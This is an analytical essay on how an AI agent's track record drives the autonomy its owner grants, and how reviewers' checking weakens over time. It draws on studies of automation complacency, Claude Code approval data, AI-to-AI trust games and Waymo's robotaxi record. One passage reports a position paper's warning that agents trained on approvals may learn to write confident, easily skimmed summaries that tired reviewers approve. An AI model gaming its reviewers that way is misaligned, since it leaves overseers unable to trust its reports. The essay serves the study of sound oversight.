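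Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, a survey of 84 works, distinguish self-fulfilling predictions from self-negating ones. A forecast that a patient will probably die can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, and a forecast that a patient will be back in hospital can prompt follow-up care that prevents it. The lender's forecasts are self-fulfilling, so they creep in one direction. A good record that earns an agent harder work is self-negating, which is why the owner overshoots. (If more autonomy made the agent *more* reliable, with $k = -0.005$, the same rule would settle at 0.89 with a failure rate of 0.56%.)

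The owner can stop the swings by using all past reviews instead of only the latest. With $k = 0.06$, an owner who applies the rule to the average failure rate so far grants 0, 0.80, 0.32, 0.35 and then 0.36. Farina and Perdomo (2026) prove a much more general result in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*. If a learning method's average loss approaches that of the best single model in hindsight, then no single model would have done much better than a random choice among the models the method has used, judged on the data those models produced. This holds however strongly the models affected the data. Pooling all past data is one such method for squared error.

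A company may only be able to change its model a few dozen times a year, and an owner probably changes an agent's permissions less often. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives a method whose number of deployments grows roughly with the number of parameters times the logarithm of the precision required. It also shows that the average of the random mixture, a single stable model, can replace the mixture when the loss meets the earlier conditions and $\rho$ is at most 1.

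Even a settled level of autonomy may not be the best one for the owner. Suppose autonomy is worth $a(1-20f) - a^2/2$, so delegation has benefits, failures reduce them, and each further step adds less. An owner who treats the failure rate as fixed will choose $1-20f$. That rule leaves out the fact that more autonomy raises the failure rate on everything the agent does. With $k = 0.02$, an owner who accounted for this would choose 0.44, with a failure rate of 1.9%. The stable level of 0.57 is therefore too high, and the records collected at that level wouldn't show it.

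### How far the theorems carry over

*On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) studies a class of problems with a quadratic loss and a response that can be a straight line. The worked example is one of these problems, with $a$ as the parameter and $1-20f(a)$ as the response. Retraining is then the owner's rule, and $\rho$ is $20k$, which is 0.4 in the case that settles and 1.2 in the case that swings.

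They also prove that once $\rho$ is even slightly above 1, finding a stable point can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, and computer scientists don't expect a fast method for that. The problem is only this hard when there are many parameters. With one parameter, a stable level always exists if the response is continuous, because a line drawn from the left side of a square to the right without lifting the pencil has to cross the diagonal. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner trace that argument to economists in 1954. An owner with one setting to adjust could find the crossing by trial and error, but that may not work for an owner with forty separate permissions that affect one another.

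Real permissions are also less gradual than the dial. An agent either can delete files or can't, so the failure rate may jump. Suppose it is 1% when $a$ is below 0.5 and 4% when $a$ is 0.5 or higher. The owner's rule then sets $a$ to 0.8 in the first case and 0.2 in the second, so no level is stable. Perdomo and colleagues give an example with the same structure, in which retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever.

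Jumps are probably common, because people often act on cut-offs. In their paper on deployments, Farina and Perdomo call the usual restrictions on a model's influence "patently false in practice", citing doctors who treat every patient above a risk cut-off and schools that help students whose predicted chance of graduating is below one. Their other paper reports a jump in graduation at such a cut-off in Wisconsin. The evidence from Wisconsin is mixed, though. The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023) reported early findings from Berkeley researchers that the state's system had no effect on graduation rates among students it labelled high risk.

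The basic theory also assumes that the same model always produces the same data. If that held for an agent, cutting its autonomy back to 0 would restore the original 1% failure rate. But the agent's code can keep running in the company's systems after the owner withdraws its permissions, and the fraudsters won't forget what they learned.

A failure rate that responds slowly to changes in autonomy causes a different problem. Suppose it moves only halfway to its new level in each period. With $k = 0.06$ and autonomy raised to 0.8, the next record shows 3.4%, although the rate would climb towards 5.8% if autonomy stayed there. Under the owner's rule, this delay happens to stop the swings, and autonomy settles at 0.36. But an owner who checks only the first period after each increase would badly underestimate the eventual failure rate.

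Real records are also noisy. If the true failure rate is 2.14%, the rate measured over 100 tasks has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points, enough to move the owner's next decision by 0.29. The people in a trial may also respond differently from everyone else. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) analyses a worst case in which an app's existing users behave as the model predicts and the wider population does the opposite.

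### Extensions and real data

Performative reinforcement learning is closer to an agent's situation because it deals with sequences of actions. A policy, which is a rule for what to do in each state, takes the place of the model, and using it changes both the rewards and how one state leads to the next. Researchers have proved that retraining converges here too if the environment responds weakly enough, and have extended the result to environments that adjust gradually. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that this earlier work aimed for stable policies, which may not be optimal, and seeks the optimal policy instead.

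*Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) shows that the random mixtures that work for prediction only partly work for reinforcement learning. A mixture of policies passes a local test if taking different actions would not help, with each state weighted by how often the current policies reach it. It passes a global test if no other policy would do better, including policies that spend their time in states the current ones rarely visit. Some mixture can always pass the local test approximately, however the environment responds. But Mandal constructs a case in which one mixture passes the local test perfectly and every mixture fails the global test by a fixed margin. An agent's record is similarly weighted towards the situations the agent has been in, so an owner could find nothing to improve in the record and still be missing a much better arrangement.

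Most of this work is mathematics and simulation. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) report in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that they know of no study that has recorded a distribution map by deploying a series of models in the real world. Doing so would be expensive and sometimes unethical, and would cover only the models deployed. Experiments use invented data, or real data with an invented response added, as the credit simulation did.

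Researchers have measured single steps of the loop on real data. *Performative Power* (2022) uses earlier data on search advertising, in which moving an ad from the second position to the first raised clicks per showing by 0.0048, or about 21%. *An engine not a camera* describes a browser extension that randomly rearranged people's search results, and analyses tens of thousands of their clicks. These studies show that a system's choices can change behaviour substantially, but they don't cover what happens when somebody retrains on the changed behaviour, and they give no value of $k$ for an AI agent.

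An owner would have to estimate $k$ from the agent's own records, and ordinary records may not allow it. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, show that when a lender applies old data under a new model, the extra loss grows with the squares of the feedback's strength and the distance between the two models' predictions. For the owner with $k = 0.02$, a move from 0 to 0.8 makes the old failure rate wrong by 1.6 percentage points, and a move from 0 to 0.4 by 0.8.

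To foresee the effect of its predictions, the lender has to log the prediction each borrower received. That generally isn't enough if the prediction follows exactly from the borrower's features, because nobody can then separate the effect of the prediction from the effect of the features. Some randomness in the predictions solves this. An agent's owner has the same problem if every refund under $50 goes through automatically and every larger one is reviewed. When the small refunds go well, the owner can't tell from the log whether the agent is reliable without a reviewer or small refunds are just easy.

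## Does growing trust weaken the checking that produces the record?

The owner who kept granting autonomy and taking it back was at least reacting to an accurate failure rate. Somebody had to check the agent's work to produce that rate, and people tend to check less once an agent has done well. The failures they miss never reach the record, so the record looks better, which seems to justify checking even less.

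### How the recorded rate falls when the agent stays the same

Suppose an agent fails at 2% of its tasks, and people notice a failure only if they review the task. Over 10,000 tasks:

| Share of tasks reviewed | Actual failures | Failures noticed | Recorded failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 200 | 200 | 2% |
| 50% | 200 | 100 | 1% |
| 10% | 200 | 20 | 0.2% |

The owner can fix this by dividing the failures by the number of tasks reviewed instead of all tasks, since 20 out of 1,000 is 2% again. That works if the owner picks the reviewed tasks at random and the reviewers spot every failure they look at. Write $f$ for the true failure rate, $r$ for the share of tasks reviewed and $d$ for the share of failures that reviewers spot when they look. Then

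$$\text{recorded failure rate} = f \times r \times d.$$

A log can record $r$ but not $d$. If a bored reviewer opens every task but spots only one failure in ten, the recorded failure rate is also 0.2%, even though the log shows that every task was reviewed.

An owner might set each month's review share at 40 times the previous month's recorded failure rate, up to 100%, so that a recorded rate of 2.5% or more brings full review. Suppose the agent consistently fails on 2% of tasks, but only failures in reviewed tasks are recorded. The owner reviews everything in the first month and records 2%, then reviews 80% and records 1.6%, then reviews 64%. Ten months after the first, the owner reviews about 11% of tasks and records 0.21%. If the agent then became three times worse, the owner would review about 8.6% of tasks the next month and record 0.52%, about a quarter of the original 2%. Full review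 would return three months later.

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) describe how training could strengthen this loop. If developers treat approvals as successes and train on them, the agent may learn to write confident, easily skimmed summaries that tired people approve. The work is a position paper and presents this as a risk, not as an observed result.

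### Complacency in people

Psychologists call the human part of the loop automation complacency. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* gives the usual definition, in which a person monitors an automated system less than some standard requires and misses failures as a result. Under this definition, someone who checks less but still catches everything that matters isn't complacent.

The classic experiments come from aviation. In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) had 24 people use a simple flight simulator. They steered and managed fuel by hand while software watched four gauges and corrected faults, which occurred 16 times every ten minutes. The participants knew the software wasn't fully reliable and had to catch the faults it missed. For some people the software always caught 14 of the 16 faults, and for others it always caught 9. For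 the rest it alternated between 14 and 9 every ten minutes.

People whose software varied in reliability were soon catching more than 80% of the faults it missed, while people whose software was constant kept missing most of them. When the researchers switched the software off for the last 20 minutes, the constant group improved but never caught up. Whether the constant software caught 14 faults or 9 made no significant difference. The groups were small, and *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites other studies in which people were more complacent with more reliable systems. But in this experiment the software's steadiness was what mattered, and owners look for a long record of steady performance before granting autonomy.

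*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports the same gap after about 20 minutes in a larger version with 40 people. The gap disappeared when monitoring was the only task. This is a problem for monitoring agents, because people mostly delegate work so that they can do something else.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with a coding agent. They gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six short tasks each. They set up the agent to write correct code for two tasks, code that visibly failed the supplied tests for two, and code that passed the tests but had a hidden defect for the other two. In the instructions, they warned participants that passing the tests didn't guarantee correct code.

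Participants fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They did at least one check beyond the required tests in 65 of the 71 cases, but many of these checks couldn't have exposed the defect, such as rerunning the example supplied with the task or asking the agent to check its own code. Someone reading an activity log would have seen extra checking in 92% of cases, though participants fixed only 39% of the defects.

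Participants seemed to check more carefully after a visible failure, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when the agent had completed one task correctly in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, and the tasks varied widely in difficulty, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat it as suggestive.

The largest test of this kind comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Claude Code, the company's coding agent, has traditionally asked the user's permission before running commands. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to do coding work, and partway through each session it changed the text of one permission prompt to show a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

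Anthropic published these figures to argue for replacing the prompts with an automated check. The testers worked in a test environment, where they had less to lose than on their own projects. Since each tester saw only one dangerous prompt, the early and late figures come from different people. Testers who click through quickly may reach the fiftieth prompt more often, which would account for some of the drop. Even so, only 17% of the testers who had barely started caught the dangerous prompt.

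### What Anthropic's usage data show

The testers were unfamiliar with the project they worked on. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines what ordinary users do as they gain experience. The company analysed millions of interactions from Claude Code and from its public API, which customers can use to build their own agents on its models. Claude did much of the classifying because privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the underlying data. The researchers could follow whole sessions and compare new users with experienced ones only in Claude Code.

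Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full auto-approval, which lets the agent act without asking, in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. Interruptions rose too. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in around 9%. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops, so the two measures have different units and can't be added or netted off.)

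Scrutiny may weaken with use. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, participants described becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and skipping review when they were short of time. Repeated approval may therefore reflect habit or fatigue instead of growing trust. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts, and describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The later article on auto mode puts the figure at 97%.

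A high approval rate is weak evidence on its own, though. Even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly every command, because most are harmless. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a reviewer who catches every dangerous command and one who catches 13.6% of them will have approval rates within 0.1 percentage points of each other.

Anthropic prefers the other reading, that scrutiny moves. People who approve each step can refuse a bad one at the prompt and rarely need to interrupt. People who auto-approve have to watch and step in. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) interprets the data in the same way, as oversight changing form, while also reporting that AI companies see approval fatigue as a core weakness. A figure from the auto-mode article fits this reading as well: users reject 39% of the plans that Claude proposes, but only 3% of individual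 permission requests. They may be saving their attention for the decisions where it counts. (Rejecting a plan can also be a matter of taste, so it isn't necessarily a caught error.)

A rise in interruptions doesn't necessarily mean that users are catching a larger share of errors. When Claude sorted the reasons for a large sample of interruptions, 32% were to supply missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% came because the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much, and 7% because the user had received enough help already. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which would give them more errors to interrupt. As an invented example, suppose 6 in every 100 of a new user's turns contain an error worth stopping, and the user stops 5 of them. An experienced user with harder tasks and no approval prompts might face 18 and stop 9. Interruptions would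 nearly double, but the share of errors caught would fall from 83% to 50%.

Anthropic also notes that new users are on step-by-step approval partly because it was the default. Some of the shift away from it could be people finding the setting they had wanted from the start.

On the public API, people were involved in 87% of the agent's actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones, and Anthropic expects both figures to be too high. The drop may be unavoidable, because approving every step gets harder as the steps multiply, but it means people check less where errors are presumably more common. In Claude Code, the agent partly compensated by asking for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Those questions help only if the agent asks them at the right moments, and Anthropic says it may not.

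### Do people grant too little autonomy?

Anthropic thinks that people generally grant agents less autonomy than the models can handle, and calls the difference a "deployment overhang". The median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, but turns at the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. They grew steadily across model releases, which suggests that existing models could have worked for longer. Among Anthropic's own staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

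Anthropic also cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours. That estimate is for a 50% success rate and measures a person's time, not the model's, so Anthropic warns against comparing it directly with the length of a turn. The staff figures are better evidence, though they depend on Claude's judgement of whether each task succeeded. A defect that nobody noticed could easily count as a success, and people who had become complacent would also intervene less.

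Later data give the overhang argument some support. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. People made about 70% of the planning decisions but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan, and each prompt led to around 10 actions. Sessions in which the user seemed to be an expert on the task averaged 12 actions per prompt, compared with 5 for novices, and reached "verified success" more than twice as often. So the people best able to judge the work let the agent do more of it at a time and got better results.

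But expertise in that study means knowing the task, whereas the February study sorted people by how long they had used the agent. Dissanayake and colleagues measured both. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects and beginners 17%, but experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. If that holds more widely, we shouldn't expect people to check better by their 750th session with an agent unless they have also learned more about the work. A "verified success" can also contain defects, because passing tests can count as verification, and every hidden defect in the experiment passed the supplied tests.

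By the summer, many people had stopped reviewing individual commands. According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission prompts.

### AI agents that check each other

An owner might hand the checking to another AI agent, which doesn't get tired but may still learn to trust the agent it checks. Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, tested this with a game in which four agents must assemble a four-part password. Each agent can solve one part and must rely on its teammates for the rest, unless it pays a coin to solve a teammate's part itself. An agent that submits a wrong password dies. If nobody submits a password, the game eliminates an agent at random.

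Three of the agents ran the model under test, and the fourth followed a script that in one condition was always right. Chen compared models that carried a summary of earlier games with versions of the same models that remembered nothing. The difference shows how much checking the models dropped because of the record:

| Model | Checks per game, no memory | Checks per game, reliable history | Change |
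|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | −85% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | −76% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | −73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | −58% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | −41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | −8% |

Checking less was sensible here, because the scripted teammate never failed. When the teammate instead failed twice after three good games, the models checked more again. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 1.33 checks per game to 2.51. The Claude models also kept up their extra checking for longer when the two failures came in a row than when they were spread apart. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro aimed their extra checks at the teammate that had failed, while the Claude models checked everyone more.

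But agents in the game are never told that an answer is wrong. An agent can find out by paying to check the answer, or infer it after somebody dies submitting a wrong password. An agent that has stopped checking is therefore likely to learn about a failure from the damage it causes.

Constant checking also did badly. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest score in every condition, and 99% of its deaths happened because nobody submitted a password. Chen concludes that agents should match their checking to their teammates' reliability instead of checking as much as possible. The experiment used simple arithmetic puzzles and only five runs per model in the reliable condition, so it shows that AI reviewers can relax their checking but doesn't measure how much they would do so at real work. An owner who wants a reviewer to ignore the agent's reputation could withhold the reviewer's memory of earlier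 tasks, though this would lead to some unnecessary checks.

### Telling efficient supervision from lost detection

Checking less is efficient if people still catch nearly all the errors that matter, or if the errors they now miss do too little harm to justify the checking. It has weakened detection if people catch a smaller share of serious errors and nobody decided to accept that. Counts of approvals, interruptions or recorded failures can't distinguish the two cases, because they also change when the agent improves or the work gets harder. To tell them apart, the owner needs a set of errors known independently of whether the reviewer noticed them.

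Planted errors, which Mitchell and colleagues call canaries, are one way to estimate how many failures a reviewer misses. Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 tasks and finds 4 real failures, but catches only 5 of 25 planted ones. That 20% detection rate implies about 20 real failures, a failure rate of 2% rather than the recorded 0.4%. With only 25 planted errors, the detection rate is uncertain, and the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 6%. The planted errors also have to be about as hard to spot as the real ones. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 75% of the defects in one task and 8% in another, so an owner could change the estimate greatly by choosing which errors to plant.

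Re-examining finished work avoids that problem. The owner picks tasks at random, including ones that nobody reviewed, and has someone check them thoroughly without knowing whether they passed. If the true failure rate is 2%, a sample of 150 tasks has a 95% chance of containing at least one failure. If it is 0.2%, the chance is 26%. Finding none would be good evidence that a low recorded rate is real, provided the second check is thorough enough to find hidden defects. (It wouldn't reveal what vetoed actions would have done.)

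Mitchell and colleagues also suggest tracking how long reviews take, how often reviewers disagree with the agent and whether they ask for more information when the stakes rise. These warning signs are easy to collect but harder to interpret. Participants in the coding experiment spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't, so a sudden drop in review time is worth investigating. But a reviewer who has learned where the agent goes wrong will also get faster. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that people may change how they work to score well on the measures.

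Choosing between the two readings of Anthropic's data would require an experiment that randomly assigns similar tasks to step-by-step approval or to monitoring with interruptions, plants the same errors in both, and counts how many of the errors people catch in time. Timing matters because a refusal at a prompt comes before the action, while an interruption often comes after it. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of actions on its public API were irreversible, so catching an error after the action is usually good enough. It wasn't for Summer Yue, who noticed the deletions quickly but couldn't use a phone to stop the agent.

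Telling reviewers what they missed may help them find more defects. After the first three tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their solutions had done. The share of hidden defects that participants fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, even though they made extra checks in about 92% of cases in both rounds. Practice may explain some of the improvement.

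## What happened when robotaxis lost their safety drivers and gained new roads?

A safety driver, the person in a self-driving car who can take control, does the same job as the reviewers above but has only moments to decide. Robotaxi companies have removed these drivers from many of their cars, and one company then sent its driverless cars onto freeways. In terms of the worked example at the start, that company removed the reviewer and then changed the mix of tasks. US regulators require the companies to report crashes, so outsiders can learn more about the results of these changes than they can for most agents.

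### What a disengagement count measures

A disengagement happens when the safety driver takes over or the system hands back control. Since 2014, California has required companies to report disengagements during their tests on public roads. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026) describes the latest reports, which cover the year to November 2025. The counts leave out simulations, tests in other states and all driving under a deployment permit, so a company can stop counting disengagements once its cars enter commercial service.

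It's tempting to divide miles by disengagements and rank the companies, but the DMV says that the reports aren't designed for that. The count depends on the route and on the person in the seat as well as on the car. Say a car has 10 worrying moments per 10,000 miles in a quiet suburb and 100 downtown. A cautious safety driver takes over every time, and a relaxed one takes over 40% of the time. Disengagements per 10,000 miles are then:

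| | Cautious driver | Relaxed driver |
|---|---|---|
| Suburb | 10 | 4 |
| Downtown | 100 | 40 |

The car is the same in all four cells, but the counts differ by up to a factor of 25. The relaxed driver's count looks better, although that driver more often lets dangerous moments continue. A takeover that prevented a fatal crash also counts the same as one that avoided an awkward merge.

California is replacing disengagement reports with other measures, including system failures, cars that get stuck, and hard braking. The DMV's proposal defines hard braking as slowing by at least 3 metres per second (about 7 mph), at a deceleration above 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on roads with limits of 35 mph or more. Hard braking depends less than disengagements do on how nervous the safety driver is, although a nervous driver can brake hard too. It also still depends on the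 route.

### Simulating what the takeovers prevented

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, used simulation to fill in the outcomes that takeovers, like vetoes, leave unseen. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, describe how it handled each takeover:

1. Start from the car's position, speed and sensor data when the driver took over, and run the software that the car had that day to see where it would have gone.
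2. Check whether that path overlaps the recorded path of any other road user.
3. If it does, replace the other road user's recorded path with a predicted reaction, such as braking or swerving.
4. If the two still collide, estimate the severity from the speed, the angle and the type of object.

The third step matters because the other road users were reacting to the safety driver. For example, the software might start to slow for a pedestrian on the sidewalk, and the safety driver, seeing that the pedestrian isn't going to cross, might take over and keep going. The car behind therefore doesn't brake. If the simulation replayed that car's recorded path, the car would run into the back of the slowing Waymo.

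The data cover 6.1 million miles with trained safety drivers around Phoenix in 2019, on roads with limits up to 45 mph, plus 65,000 driverless miles through September 2020. The cars had 20 real contacts with other road users, including a pedestrian walking into a stationary car. The simulation added 27 that takeovers had prevented, for a total of 47. It also found that two of the real contacts would have been worse without the takeover. Schwall and colleagues classify those two as simulated, which gives 18 actual contacts and 29 simulated ones:

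| Type of contact | Actual | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 14 | 2 |
| Angled (crossing or turning vehicles) | 1 | 14 |
| Sideswipe | 1 | 9 |
| Other | 2 | 4 |

Safety drivers can often brake or steer away from a car that pulls out in front, but they can't do much about one that hits them from behind. So the actual contacts alone made it look as if Waymo's main problem was other people running into the back of its cars. The simulated contacts were also worse on average. Of the 17 contacts with at least a 10% chance of injuring someone, 13 were simulated.

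More than 99.9% of disengagements led to no simulated contact. Since at least 27 did, there were more than 27,000 disengagements, and Schwall and colleagues say only a tiny fraction were for safety reasons. If we knew nothing about how the takeovers would have ended, as with the vetoes earlier, the number of contacts without a safety driver could have been anywhere from 20 to over 27,000. The simulation gives a single number, 47, but we have to trust its assumptions.

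The simulation's main assumption is about how other people would have reacted. Waymo's model gives each road user one fixed reaction, but real drivers vary, and one looking at a phone may not react at all. In one case, a driver was coming the wrong way down the road late at night. The simulation had the Waymo stop in its lane, assumed the other driver was too drunk or tired to swerve, and recorded a 29 mph impact. A more alert driver might have missed the car. The simulation could also have missed contacts that would have happened, and those errors could matter more because it showed no contact for so many takeovers. If just one in 1,000 of those results was wrong, the simulation missed about as many contacts as it found.

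Schwall and colleagues acknowledge these limits, and also that 6.1 million miles is too few to determine how often the worst crashes happen. They found no crashes, real or simulated, that they would expect to cause severe or life-threatening injuries, but that result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.5 per million miles (at 95% confidence). Waymo's current benchmark for human drivers in Phoenix is 0.1 crashes with serious injuries per million miles. The definitions differ a little, but a car that had such crashes several times as often as human drivers could have produced the same result. A companion paper, *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), says that neither simulation nor real driving is enough by itself to decide that a car is ready.

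### The driverless record on city streets

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. According to the company's safety data, they had 0.67 injury-causing crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the benchmark of 3.77 for human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. They had 0.01 crashes with serious injuries or deaths per million miles, 95% fewer than the human benchmark of 0.21.

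The human benchmark comes from police reports. Waymo adjusts it for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and raises the injury figure to allow for unreported crashes. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which is independent of Waymo, handled unreported crashes differently in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Its researchers reviewed crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers. The rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower overall, almost the same reduction as Waymo's own figure.

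The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted two limits of the IIHS study. Robotaxis often drive empty, so fewer people can be injured in a collision. Waymo also ran no driverless cars on freeways during the study period, and freeways account for 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes.

A rough comparison shows that Waymo's driverless cars have done better than the supervised record predicted. The 2020 paper reports 8 contacts, real or simulated, that were bad enough to set off an airbag in any vehicle. That is about 1.3 per million miles, roughly the same as the human benchmark for Phoenix. Waymo's driverless cars in Phoenix now have a rate of 0.30, less than a quarter as high. The gap is too large to be chance, even with only 8 events. The most likely reason is that Waymo improved the software in the following years, though the simulation may also have been too pessimistic, and the cars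 now serve a different mix of streets.

So the old record no longer applied here either, although the change was for the better. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, sees the outdated record as a reason for caution. In *Waymo suspends driverless freeway rides nationwide after California ban* (Sataua, 2026), he points out that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so many of the 271 million miles may have been driven by versions no longer on the road.

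### Freeways

Waymo began taking passengers on California freeways in November 2025. On May 18, 2026, some of its cars drove into active construction zones, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. Waymo paused freeway rides nationwide. In June it filed a federal recall report describing more than a dozen cases of its cars entering closed freeway work zones (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Freeway rides started to return in late July, after new restrictions and what the DMV calls corrective actions (Holt, 2026, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*).

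On November 5, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another Waymo tried to pass Highway Patrol cars that were driving slowly on Interstate 280 to hold back the traffic behind them, which is called a traffic break. An officer had to swerve in front of the car to slow it down.

On November 11, the California DMV called Waymo's driverless cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" and barred them from the state's freeways. The ban applies to both Waymo's driverless-testing permit and its deployment permit, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides in its other markets too. It still carries passengers on city streets, and it tests on freeways with a specialist in the car.

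Waymo replied that the Route 101 incident involved no injuries or collisions, and called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". It also said that its cars had driven on California highways for years before it offered freeway rides to the public (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). As of November 18, the DMV had set no timetable for lifting the ban.

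### What the street record left out

Waymo's reply is consistent with its street record, which shows that the cars rarely hit anything. None of the November incidents contradicts that record. But a car that drives into a work zone without crashing doesn't appear in crash statistics for any kind of road, so even a study of every crash in those 271 million miles might not have shown how the cars respond to cones. Waymo's human benchmark also excludes freeways, so its headline percentages don't compare freeway driving.

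The lack of collisions isn't very reassuring either. The recall report and the November 5 incident together account for at least 16 incursions. Even if all of them ended harmlessly, the chance of hitting someone could still be as high as 17% per incursion (again at 95% confidence). That calculation also assumes the incursions were independent, and they weren't. Cars in a fleet share software, so if one mishandles a closure, the next two can do the same, as may have happened on Route 101. For the same reason, a million miles driven by one company's cars contain less variety than a million miles driven by thousands of different people.

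The years of freeway testing are more puzzling, because those miles were on the right kind of road. Specialists who saw cones ahead may have steered around them before the car showed what it would do. The test cars may also have met few active closures. Or the tests may have turned up incursions that Waymo thought it had fixed, as it seems to have thought in July. We'd need the test logs to tell which explanation is right.

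The DMV wants proof that Waymo's cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, but the ban makes this difficult to gather. While the ban lasts, Waymo can't collect driverless freeway miles in California, so it has to rely mainly on simulation, closed courses and supervised driving, all of which it had before November 2025. It could learn more from the supervised miles by simulating every takeover near a closure to check whether the car would have driven into the closure, even if it would have hit nothing.

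### What 50,000 test miles can show

California had rewritten its permit rules a few months before the ban. Under the rules announced in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must test with a safety driver and then without one before it can apply for commercial deployment. Each phase of testing requires 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones. The company must also prepare a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that its hardware, software and operations are safe.

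Fifty thousand miles is too short a distance to reveal much about how often a car crashes, although one person would take several years to drive it. The next table is based on Waymo's human benchmarks and the assumption that crashes happen independently at a constant rate. The last column gives the distance a car would have to drive without a crash of a given type to show, at 95% confidence, that it has such crashes less often than human drivers.

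| Type of crash | Human rate per million miles | Chance that a car with the human rate has none in 50,000 miles | Crash-free miles needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 3.77 | 83% | 0.8 million |
| Airbag in any vehicle | 1.61 | 92% | 1.9 million |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 99% | 14 million |

A car with five times the human rate of injury crashes would still have a 39% chance of driving 50,000 miles without one. Driving that far without an injury crash therefore rules out only rates above about 60 per million miles, or 16 times the human benchmark.

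The requirement works much better for common faults. If a car gets stuck in the road once every 10,000 miles on average, it has a more than 99% chance of getting stuck at least once in 50,000 miles. But the company has to drive those miles where the fault can appear. Suppose a car meets an active freeway closure once per 20,000 freeway miles on average. If all 50,000 test miles are on freeways, it will meet an average of 2.5 closures. If only 5,000 are, it has a 78% chance of meeting none.

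Most of the evidence about serious crashes therefore has to come from the safety case. The mileage rule still requires companies to test without a safety driver before they deploy without one, so some of the record comes from the new conditions. The rules also let the DMV restrict where, how fast and in what weather a company's cars may drive, and how many it may run, so it can withdraw one permission and leave the rest. Under the November order, Waymo similarly lost freeways but kept its street service.

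How much of a street record should count towards freeways is partly a statistical question, which a later section takes up.

### Tesla's robotaxis

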